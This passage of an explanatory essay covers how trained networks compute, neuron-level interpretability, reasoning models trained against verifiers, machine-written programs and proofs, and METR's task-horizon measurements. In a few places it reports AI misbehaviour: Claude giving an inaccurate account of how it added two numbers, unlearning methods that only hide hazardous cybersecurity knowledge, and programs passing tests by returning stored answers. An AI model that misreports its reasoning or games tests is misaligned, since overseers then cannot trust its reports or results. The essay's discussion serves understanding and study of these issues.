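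Later work on a larger model found a similar mixture. In a 2025 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, company researchers traced how its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the total, and another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Combining these results gives 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, which is how people explain addition in its training text.

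Claude's internal steps can also look more like a plan than a set of reflexes. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* (2025) describes how the same researchers gave Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it" and asked for the next one. Before writing any of the new line, Claude had activated "rabbit" as a possible rhyme, and it then wrote a line ending with that word.

Program search and heuristics may overlap more than they seem to. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 tracks a remainder, as do the positions on a circle in the addition network. Nikankin and colleagues accept earlier evidence that language models use such circular patterns for addition, but consider them one part of a more complicated mechanism. The training also differed. The small network had only 12,769 sums to learn, and it was trained on a portion of them thousands of times. Any particular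 sum is rare in a language model's training data, which contains trillions of tokens about other things, so several rough methods that each help a little may lower the model's loss sooner than one exact method would.

### How readable are single neurons?

Most researchers stopped trying to read large networks neuron by neuron because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In two well-known examples from a paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Researchers therefore trained other networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the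 concepts.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had worked with Olah on InceptionV1, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata blamed the confusion mainly on poor tools and flaws in the design of early networks. The cat-and-car neuron, for example, turns out to respond to V-shapes, including V-shaped flames and foxes' faces. Other neurons start with one meaning and develop others from it. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

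Cammarata's preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. The new estimate for that model, from a sample of 500 neurons, is about 70%, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7% to 90% that some enthusiasts cited compares different models and standards.

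Other groups reached compatible results by different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a circuit takes no more neurons than it would take features from a sparse autoencoder. Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that people can describe neurons briefly and predict when they activate.

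*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases it raises the probability of "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

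Neel Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata's essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still mix meanings, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Nanda also doubts that understanding each neuron would reveal everything a network does, since a harmless-looking neuron could have another role in combination with others. The 226 − 68 example supports this doubt, because even a perfect description of the neuron for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't explain how the model gets 158.

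The readable neurons in a trained network could be parts of general procedures or a vast number of narrow rules. Mowshowitz reads Cammarata's results the second way, as intelligence by brute force, in which the network adds another neuron for each new concept.

### What a learned procedure costs

A learned procedure has no author who could explain it. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) compares networks to plants, which people grow, and ordinary programs to bridges, which people construct. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what happens inside it. The new methods reduce that ignorance, but they describe only parts of large models and cannot yet replace a specification.

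A trained network can reach a correct answer by a bad procedure. Researchers at OpenAI and Google examined how an image network distinguished woks from frying pans. It used their shapes, but it also treated noodles as evidence of a wok. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* reports that adding noodles to the corner of a picture fooled the network 45% of the time. The rule had worked in training because people often photograph woks with noodles in them.

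Developers can try to repair a network without further training by altering its internal activity. In 2024 Anthropic researchers found a pattern in Claude that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge even when it was irrelevant. This method can change behaviour powerfully, but it is very different from correcting one condition in one of XCON's rules. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changes to many neurons, though most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

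Removing knowledge is especially difficult. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested methods meant to make models forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. Most appeared to hide the information instead of deleting it, though a test of the model's answers would suggest that it was gone.

A further objection would apply even if people could read every weight. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, argue that ordinary training aims at the wrong target for tasks that need exact reasoning. Let the loss ℓ(*x*, θ) be 1 if a model with parameters θ gets problem *x* wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Ordinary training tries to lower the average over problems like those in the training data, while an exact procedure has to be right on every valid problem:

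$$\text{statistical learning: } \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\ell(x,\theta)] \qquad\qquad \text{exact learning: } \; \max_{x}\, \ell(x,\theta)$$

A model that fails on one problem in a million has an average loss of only 0.000001, but its worst-case loss is 1. Such problems rarely come up in training, so training does little to correct the failure.

György and colleagues prove that this gap can be large even for very simple rules. A learner may need an enormous number of examples to learn the rule itself rather than a shortcut that usually gives the same answer, unless someone tailors the learner or the data to the task. They also cite experiments in which transformers solved new logic problems perfectly when the problems resembled the training data, but did no better than chance on problems from a different source. The transformers were large enough to represent the correct procedure, but they had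 not learned it.

Many of the failures that György and colleagues cite in commercial models come from 2023 to 2025, and they acknowledge that newer models often get those problems right. They doubt that the repairs are fundamental, because people have kept finding new failures of the same kind. The small addition network shows that ordinary training can sometimes produce a nearly exact procedure, but it had only 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could check them all. Nobody can check every possible question about tax law, which is one of the uses György and colleagues have in mind.

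In practice, a language model doesn't have to do the exact work itself. It can pass 226 − 68 to a calculator, or write and run a short program, and the hand-written tool will subtract correctly every time. The model handles the language, and György and colleagues themselves consider learning the best way to deal with the variety of ordinary language, because formal systems break down when nobody has entered some obvious fact. But the model must still decide what to calculate. If it reads "a third off" as "a third of the price", the final answer will be wrong even though the calculator makes no mistake.

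## 2024 to 2026: models that reason at length and write programs

A network that reads digits does the same amount of arithmetic for every image, however hard the digit is to read. Early language models worked the same way. GPT-3 used about 350 billion operations per token, whether the token was a comma or the answer to a hard arithmetic problem.

Since 2024, developers have trained models to write out their reasoning before they answer, so a trained model can use more compute on a hard question than on an easy one. Researchers call the compute used to produce an answer test-time compute. Game programs could already use more of it by searching for longer, and Jones had measured how far such search can replace training in the board game Hex. The new language models can also write ordinary software, and even mathematical proofs, on a scale that people could not manage by hand.

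### Why a network has to write down its steps

A transformer with 100 layers can do only about 100 sequential rounds of calculation before producing a token. Wider layers let it do more in each round but don't add rounds. XCON's thousand or so rule firings each depended on earlier ones, so a 100-layer network could not imitate them in a single pass without a shortcut.

A model can get around the limit by writing out its working, which is known as a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so the next pass can build on the result of the last one. A model with 100 layers that writes 500 tokens of working runs those layers 500 times in sequence, which allows up to 50,000 rounds.

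Some problems don't need a long sequence of steps. In an easy Sudoku, a solver can fill in many of the blanks independently, so extra processors help. In a hard one, each blank depends on others that are still empty, so the extra processors have to wait. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and planning are often like the hard Sudoku.

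Their simplest example is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes under a scheme called Rule 110. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The combinations 111, 100 and 000 give 0, and the other five give 1. With zeros beyond both ends, the row 00010 develops like this:

$$00010 \rightarrow 00110 \rightarrow 01110 \rightarrow 11010$$

Each step is trivial, but nobody knows a general way to find row 1,000 without working through the rows before it. Mathematicians have proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so a fast parallel method for it would give a fast parallel method for every problem that computers can solve in reasonable time. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

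Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if a network can solve inputs of size *n* with a width that grows no faster than some power of *n* and a depth that grows no faster than some power of log *n*. They call all other problems inherently serial. A transformer's depth is fixed, so if the common belief is right, one pass cannot solve inherently serial problems in general. An exponentially wide network could make up for the missing depth, but nobody could build it. But a transformer that writes out each row of Rule 110 only has to apply the eight rules to the previous row to get the next one.

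The argument concerns the worst cases of a problem. Many everyday cases may have shortcuts, and an approximate answer may need fewer steps. Repeated passes also don't always help. Liu and colleagues prove that diffusion models, which make pictures by gradually removing noise, cannot solve inherently serial problems if their network has a fixed depth, however many steps they take.

### Training against a verifier

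Long reasoning gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will finish a 50-step solution without a mistake only 8% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 95% of the time. A model has to become very reliable, or learn to detect and correct its mistakes, before long reasoning helps much.

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first well-known model trained to reason at length. OpenAI published few details of the training, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained its own reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek's method is reinforcement learning with a verifier, an automatic check of whether an answer is right:

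1. The model receives a problem with a known answer and writes several solutions, for example 16.
2. The verifier compares each final answer with the known one and gives the solution a score *r* of 1 or 0. For programming problems, it runs the code on tests.
3. The training program works out how each solution did compared with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

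4. Gradient descent makes every token in the solutions with a positive *A* more probable and every token in those with a negative *A* less probable.

If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, which is why Patel told Sutton that training on human text is a useful starting point.

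DeepSeek first tried this on a model it called R1-Zero, which had no examples of good reasoning to copy. During training, the model's success rate on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The AIME is a school contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing rarely works. R1-Zero's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although the training score depended only on the final answer and a required layout.

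### What longer reasoning and more attempts buy

A model can use extra compute to write one longer solution or to write many separate ones. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of o1 gives results for both on the AIME:

| How the model answered | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, one answer | 12% |
| o1, one answer after long reasoning | 74% |
| o1, most common of 64 answers | 83% |
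| o1, best of 1,000 answers, chosen by a learned scoring function | 93% |

Voting among 64 attempts removed about a third of o1's errors but used 64 times as much computation as a single attempt. Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one, but when a verifier can check each answer, a single success is enough, however rare. Bradley Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that a model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults in one attempt, and 56% when it had 250 attempts and any success counted.

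OpenAI's charts also show o1's accuracy rising by roughly equal amounts with each tenfold increase in the compute used for either reinforcement learning or reasoning. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives the same pattern for reasoning from a model in which a solver moves at random through a network of skills. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord compared the slopes of OpenAI's charts and estimated that a gain that takes 100 times as much reasoning would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. His estimate comes from one model on one test. The extra training also has the advantage of being done only once, while the extra reasoning is repeated for each problem.

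The largest public study of returns to reinforcement learning found a ceiling. In 2025 Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time to compare ways of training language models on problems with checkable answers. The success rate *R* followed an S-shaped curve in compute, *C*:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

*R*<sub>0</sub> is the success rate before training, *A* is the ceiling, *B* sets the steepness of the curve, and *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run predicted the second half well. Some methods had higher ceilings than others, but many popular adjustments only changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling.

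The evidence from commercial models is cruder. In November 2026 OpenAI published how well its models predicted text before any reinforcement learning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning. Ord suspects that the flat stretch is an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on little text. The models also began dividing text into tokens differently during this period. Prediction has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

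Extra attempts were a poor investment for early language models, according to Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, because a weak model mostly produced more bad answers. Developers got more from the same compute by training a better model. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, works out this dependence for a simplified learner. The share of problems still unsolved after *k* attempts falls as

$$k^{-\beta_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad \beta_{\text{eff}} = \min\{\beta, \gamma(N)\}$$

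where γ rises as the learner trains on more examples, *N*, and β depends on how many of the problems are intrinsically hard. With an exponent of 0.5, halving the failures takes four times as many attempts. With an exponent of 1, it takes twice as many. Training raises the exponent until it reaches β, so Levi recommends training up to about that point and then paying for more attempts. Simulations and two small tests on real data agreed with the theory, but a linear learner is a long way from a commercial language model.

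Liu and colleagues read several 2025 studies as evidence that models learn both quick heuristics and slower, more general procedures from text. A model with too little room to reason falls back on the heuristics. On this reading, reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to use procedures it already has, which would explain why a few million right-or-wrong scores were enough to change R1-Zero so much.

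### Machine-written programs

Most of Eurisko's changes to its own heuristics produced nonsense. A language model can propose better changes to a program, because it has learned from a great deal of code what sensible changes look like.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models in this way. People supply a working program, mark the parts that may change, and write an evaluation function that runs the program and scores it. AlphaEvolve then repeats a simple loop:

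1. It picks a good program from those it has tried and puts it in a prompt, along with some others and their scores.
2. A language model proposes a change to the code.
3. The evaluation function runs the new program and scores it.
4. Promising programs go into the collection for later rounds.

Google used AlphaEvolve to improve the program that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that runs out of memory may still have idle processors, which go to waste. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for choosing a machine for each job, and engineers tested it in a simulator on records of past work. Once in use, the formula recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. Google preferred it to a neural network trained for the same task because it performed better and engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do.

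Mathematicians can write proofs as programs in the language Lean, and a checker confirms every step. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's model Claude had found the proof with Alpöge's guidance. Alpöge described steering the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Lean's community certified the proof the next day. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines, which would take a person writing 100 lines every day almost 480 years to type. A similar calculation led Turing to look for a faster method than programming.

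The first version was far longer than necessary, and within days Anthropic had used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*, 2026). The length made no difference to the checker, a hand-written program that applies the same rules of logic to each line, whoever wrote it.

These cases suggest that XCON and Cyc were held back by their reliance on human authors, not by the limits of programs themselves. People could not find, state and maintain enough rules. A model can write them much faster, and the result keeps the advantages of ordinary code. Extra compute improves the finished program only if it goes to the model that writes the program.

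People then have to supply the evaluation function instead of the program. A model could easily have written XCON's new rules, but Digital's experts would still have had to check the configurations, which took much longer than producing them. Nobody could have written a test for Cyc's melted statue without first thinking of that case.

### How long a task models can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve:

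$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here *t* is the time people take to do a task, *b* sets how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon, the value of *t* at which that probability is one half. The horizon measures human working time, and the model itself often works for much less time.

By this measure, o1 had a horizon of about 40 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, about 12 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's original tasks then became too easy, and its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR added harder tasks for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). They found that the best public models had horizons of up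 to 27 hours on these tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from earlier in 2026, measured the same pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' compute. Developers would then be unable to multiply the compute used for reinforcement learning without multiplying their total compute. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

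The trend is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical people, by about as much as individuals differ, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A reported horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

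### How little one score teaches

A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, as Turing noted of rewards and punishments. It carries less when the result is nearly certain in advance. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens to solve a short mathematics problem and a million tokens to complete a programming job that would take a person several days:

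| Task | Chance of success | Information in one score | Tokens written per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short problem | 50% | 1 bit | 1,000 |
| Long job | 50% | 1 bit | 1 million |
| Long job | 1% | 0.08 bits | 12 million |

Ordinary text provides far more information to learn from. At a loss of 2, each token contains about 2.9 bits that the model did not predict. Most of that is accidental detail, but if even a tenth of it were useful, the model would learn nearly 300,000 bits from a million tokens of text, compared with one bit from the long job. The score also applies to the whole attempt, so when a program fails because of one bad line, training makes all its good lines less probable too. Only many more attempts can separate the good lines from the bad one.

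One bit of feedback per solution can be enough to improve a model substantially. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in 10,400 steps of 512 solutions each, which produced about 5.3 million scores. At no more than one bit each, the scores contained less than a megabyte of information, but training on them raised the model's success rate fivefold. If a model already has a thousand ways of tackling a problem, choosing among them takes only about 10 bits, while teaching it a new subject would take far more.

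Developers can get more feedback from a long attempt by scoring its parts, for instance with a separate test for each function in a program. But people or software must write those tests, and each test may give the model another way to pass without doing the intended task. For example, a program can pass by recognising the test cases and returning stored answers.

### When checking is slow

In *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026), Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues argue that the time needed to check an answer limits learning as much as data or compute does. They call this time the feedback information loop. The systems that made reinforcement learning famous could check an answer in under a second and needed millions of checks: about 5 million for both AlphaGo Zero and DeepSeek-R1, and 80 million for AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs. Slower checks add up quickly when each has to wait for the last:

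| Time per check | 1,000 checks | 1 million checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 1 minute | 17 hours | 694 days |
| 1 hour | 42 days | 114 years |
| 1 week | 19 years | 19,165 years |

Testing a piece of code for a graphics processor takes 2 to 30 minutes, and making a new chemical can take several weeks.

The right-hand column overstates the problem, because a learner can check many answers at once. R1-Zero received its 5.3 million scores in 10,400 batches of about 512. If each check had taken an hour and DeepSeek could have run 512 at once, checking would have taken about 14 months instead of centuries. If each check had taken a week, it would still have taken 200 years. Running checks in parallel is also much more expensive when each one needs a chemistry laboratory instead of a processor.

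Slow checking also limits search with a finished model. In a time *B*, with *k* checks running at once and each taking a time τ, there is room for *M* = *kB*/τ attempts. If each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^{M}$$

Suppose a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and one checker has ten weeks to test its answers. If each check takes a minute, the model can make about 100,000 attempts and is almost certain to succeed. If each check takes a week, it can make only ten, and its chance of succeeding at least once is 1%. Raising *p*, its success rate per attempt, to one in ten would lift that chance to 65%.

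Rozanov and colleagues therefore propose raising *p* with human knowledge. They tested this on models writing code for graphics processors. Their method followed the order a human engineer would use, first getting the code to run, then making it correct, then making it fast, whereas the standard approach combines these goals into one score. Their method beat the leading methods with models of several sizes. This is modest evidence for built-in knowledge, because the checks took minutes and the hypothesis is mainly about tasks that take days or weeks.

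The other solution is to replace the slow check with a fast substitute, as Google did when it used a simulator to test AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula. Rozanov and colleagues reply that simulators need their own data and never quite match reality. That is a fair objection for chemistry, but it was evidently not a major obstacle in a data centre that keeps records of every job.

### Work that no program can mark

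Some answers can't be checked automatically. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between models' performance on tasks with checkable answers and their performance on open-ended tasks. They had leading AI agents do open-ended research on AI and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

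In its November 2026 tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and notes that progress may not have sped up on tasks that can't be checked automatically.

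Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on open-ended tasks that are hard to score. The best figures on everyday research come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often the company's agents finished real research tasks unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

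By those figures, the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed half the time is roughly three hours or less, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Naam emphasizes this difference in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that real work is messier than any test a computer can mark, and that horizons inside OpenAI, at a stricter 80% success rate, grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. The OpenAI and METR figures cover different tasks and models, but those differences seem unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

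A clear score doesn't guarantee success either. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spend about $2,500 of work on each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that fail. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, and the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. Agents were often cheaper than people for small improvements but fell behind as the budget grew. Contestants had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, so the easy ideas were gone. METR also ran the test before the strongest models of late 2026 came out.

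Models may be getting better at open-ended work but improving even faster at checkable work, so that the gap Kapoor and colleagues describe keeps growing. The evidence from 2026 fits this explanation best, but nobody has yet measured both kinds of work on the same scale for long enough to be sure.
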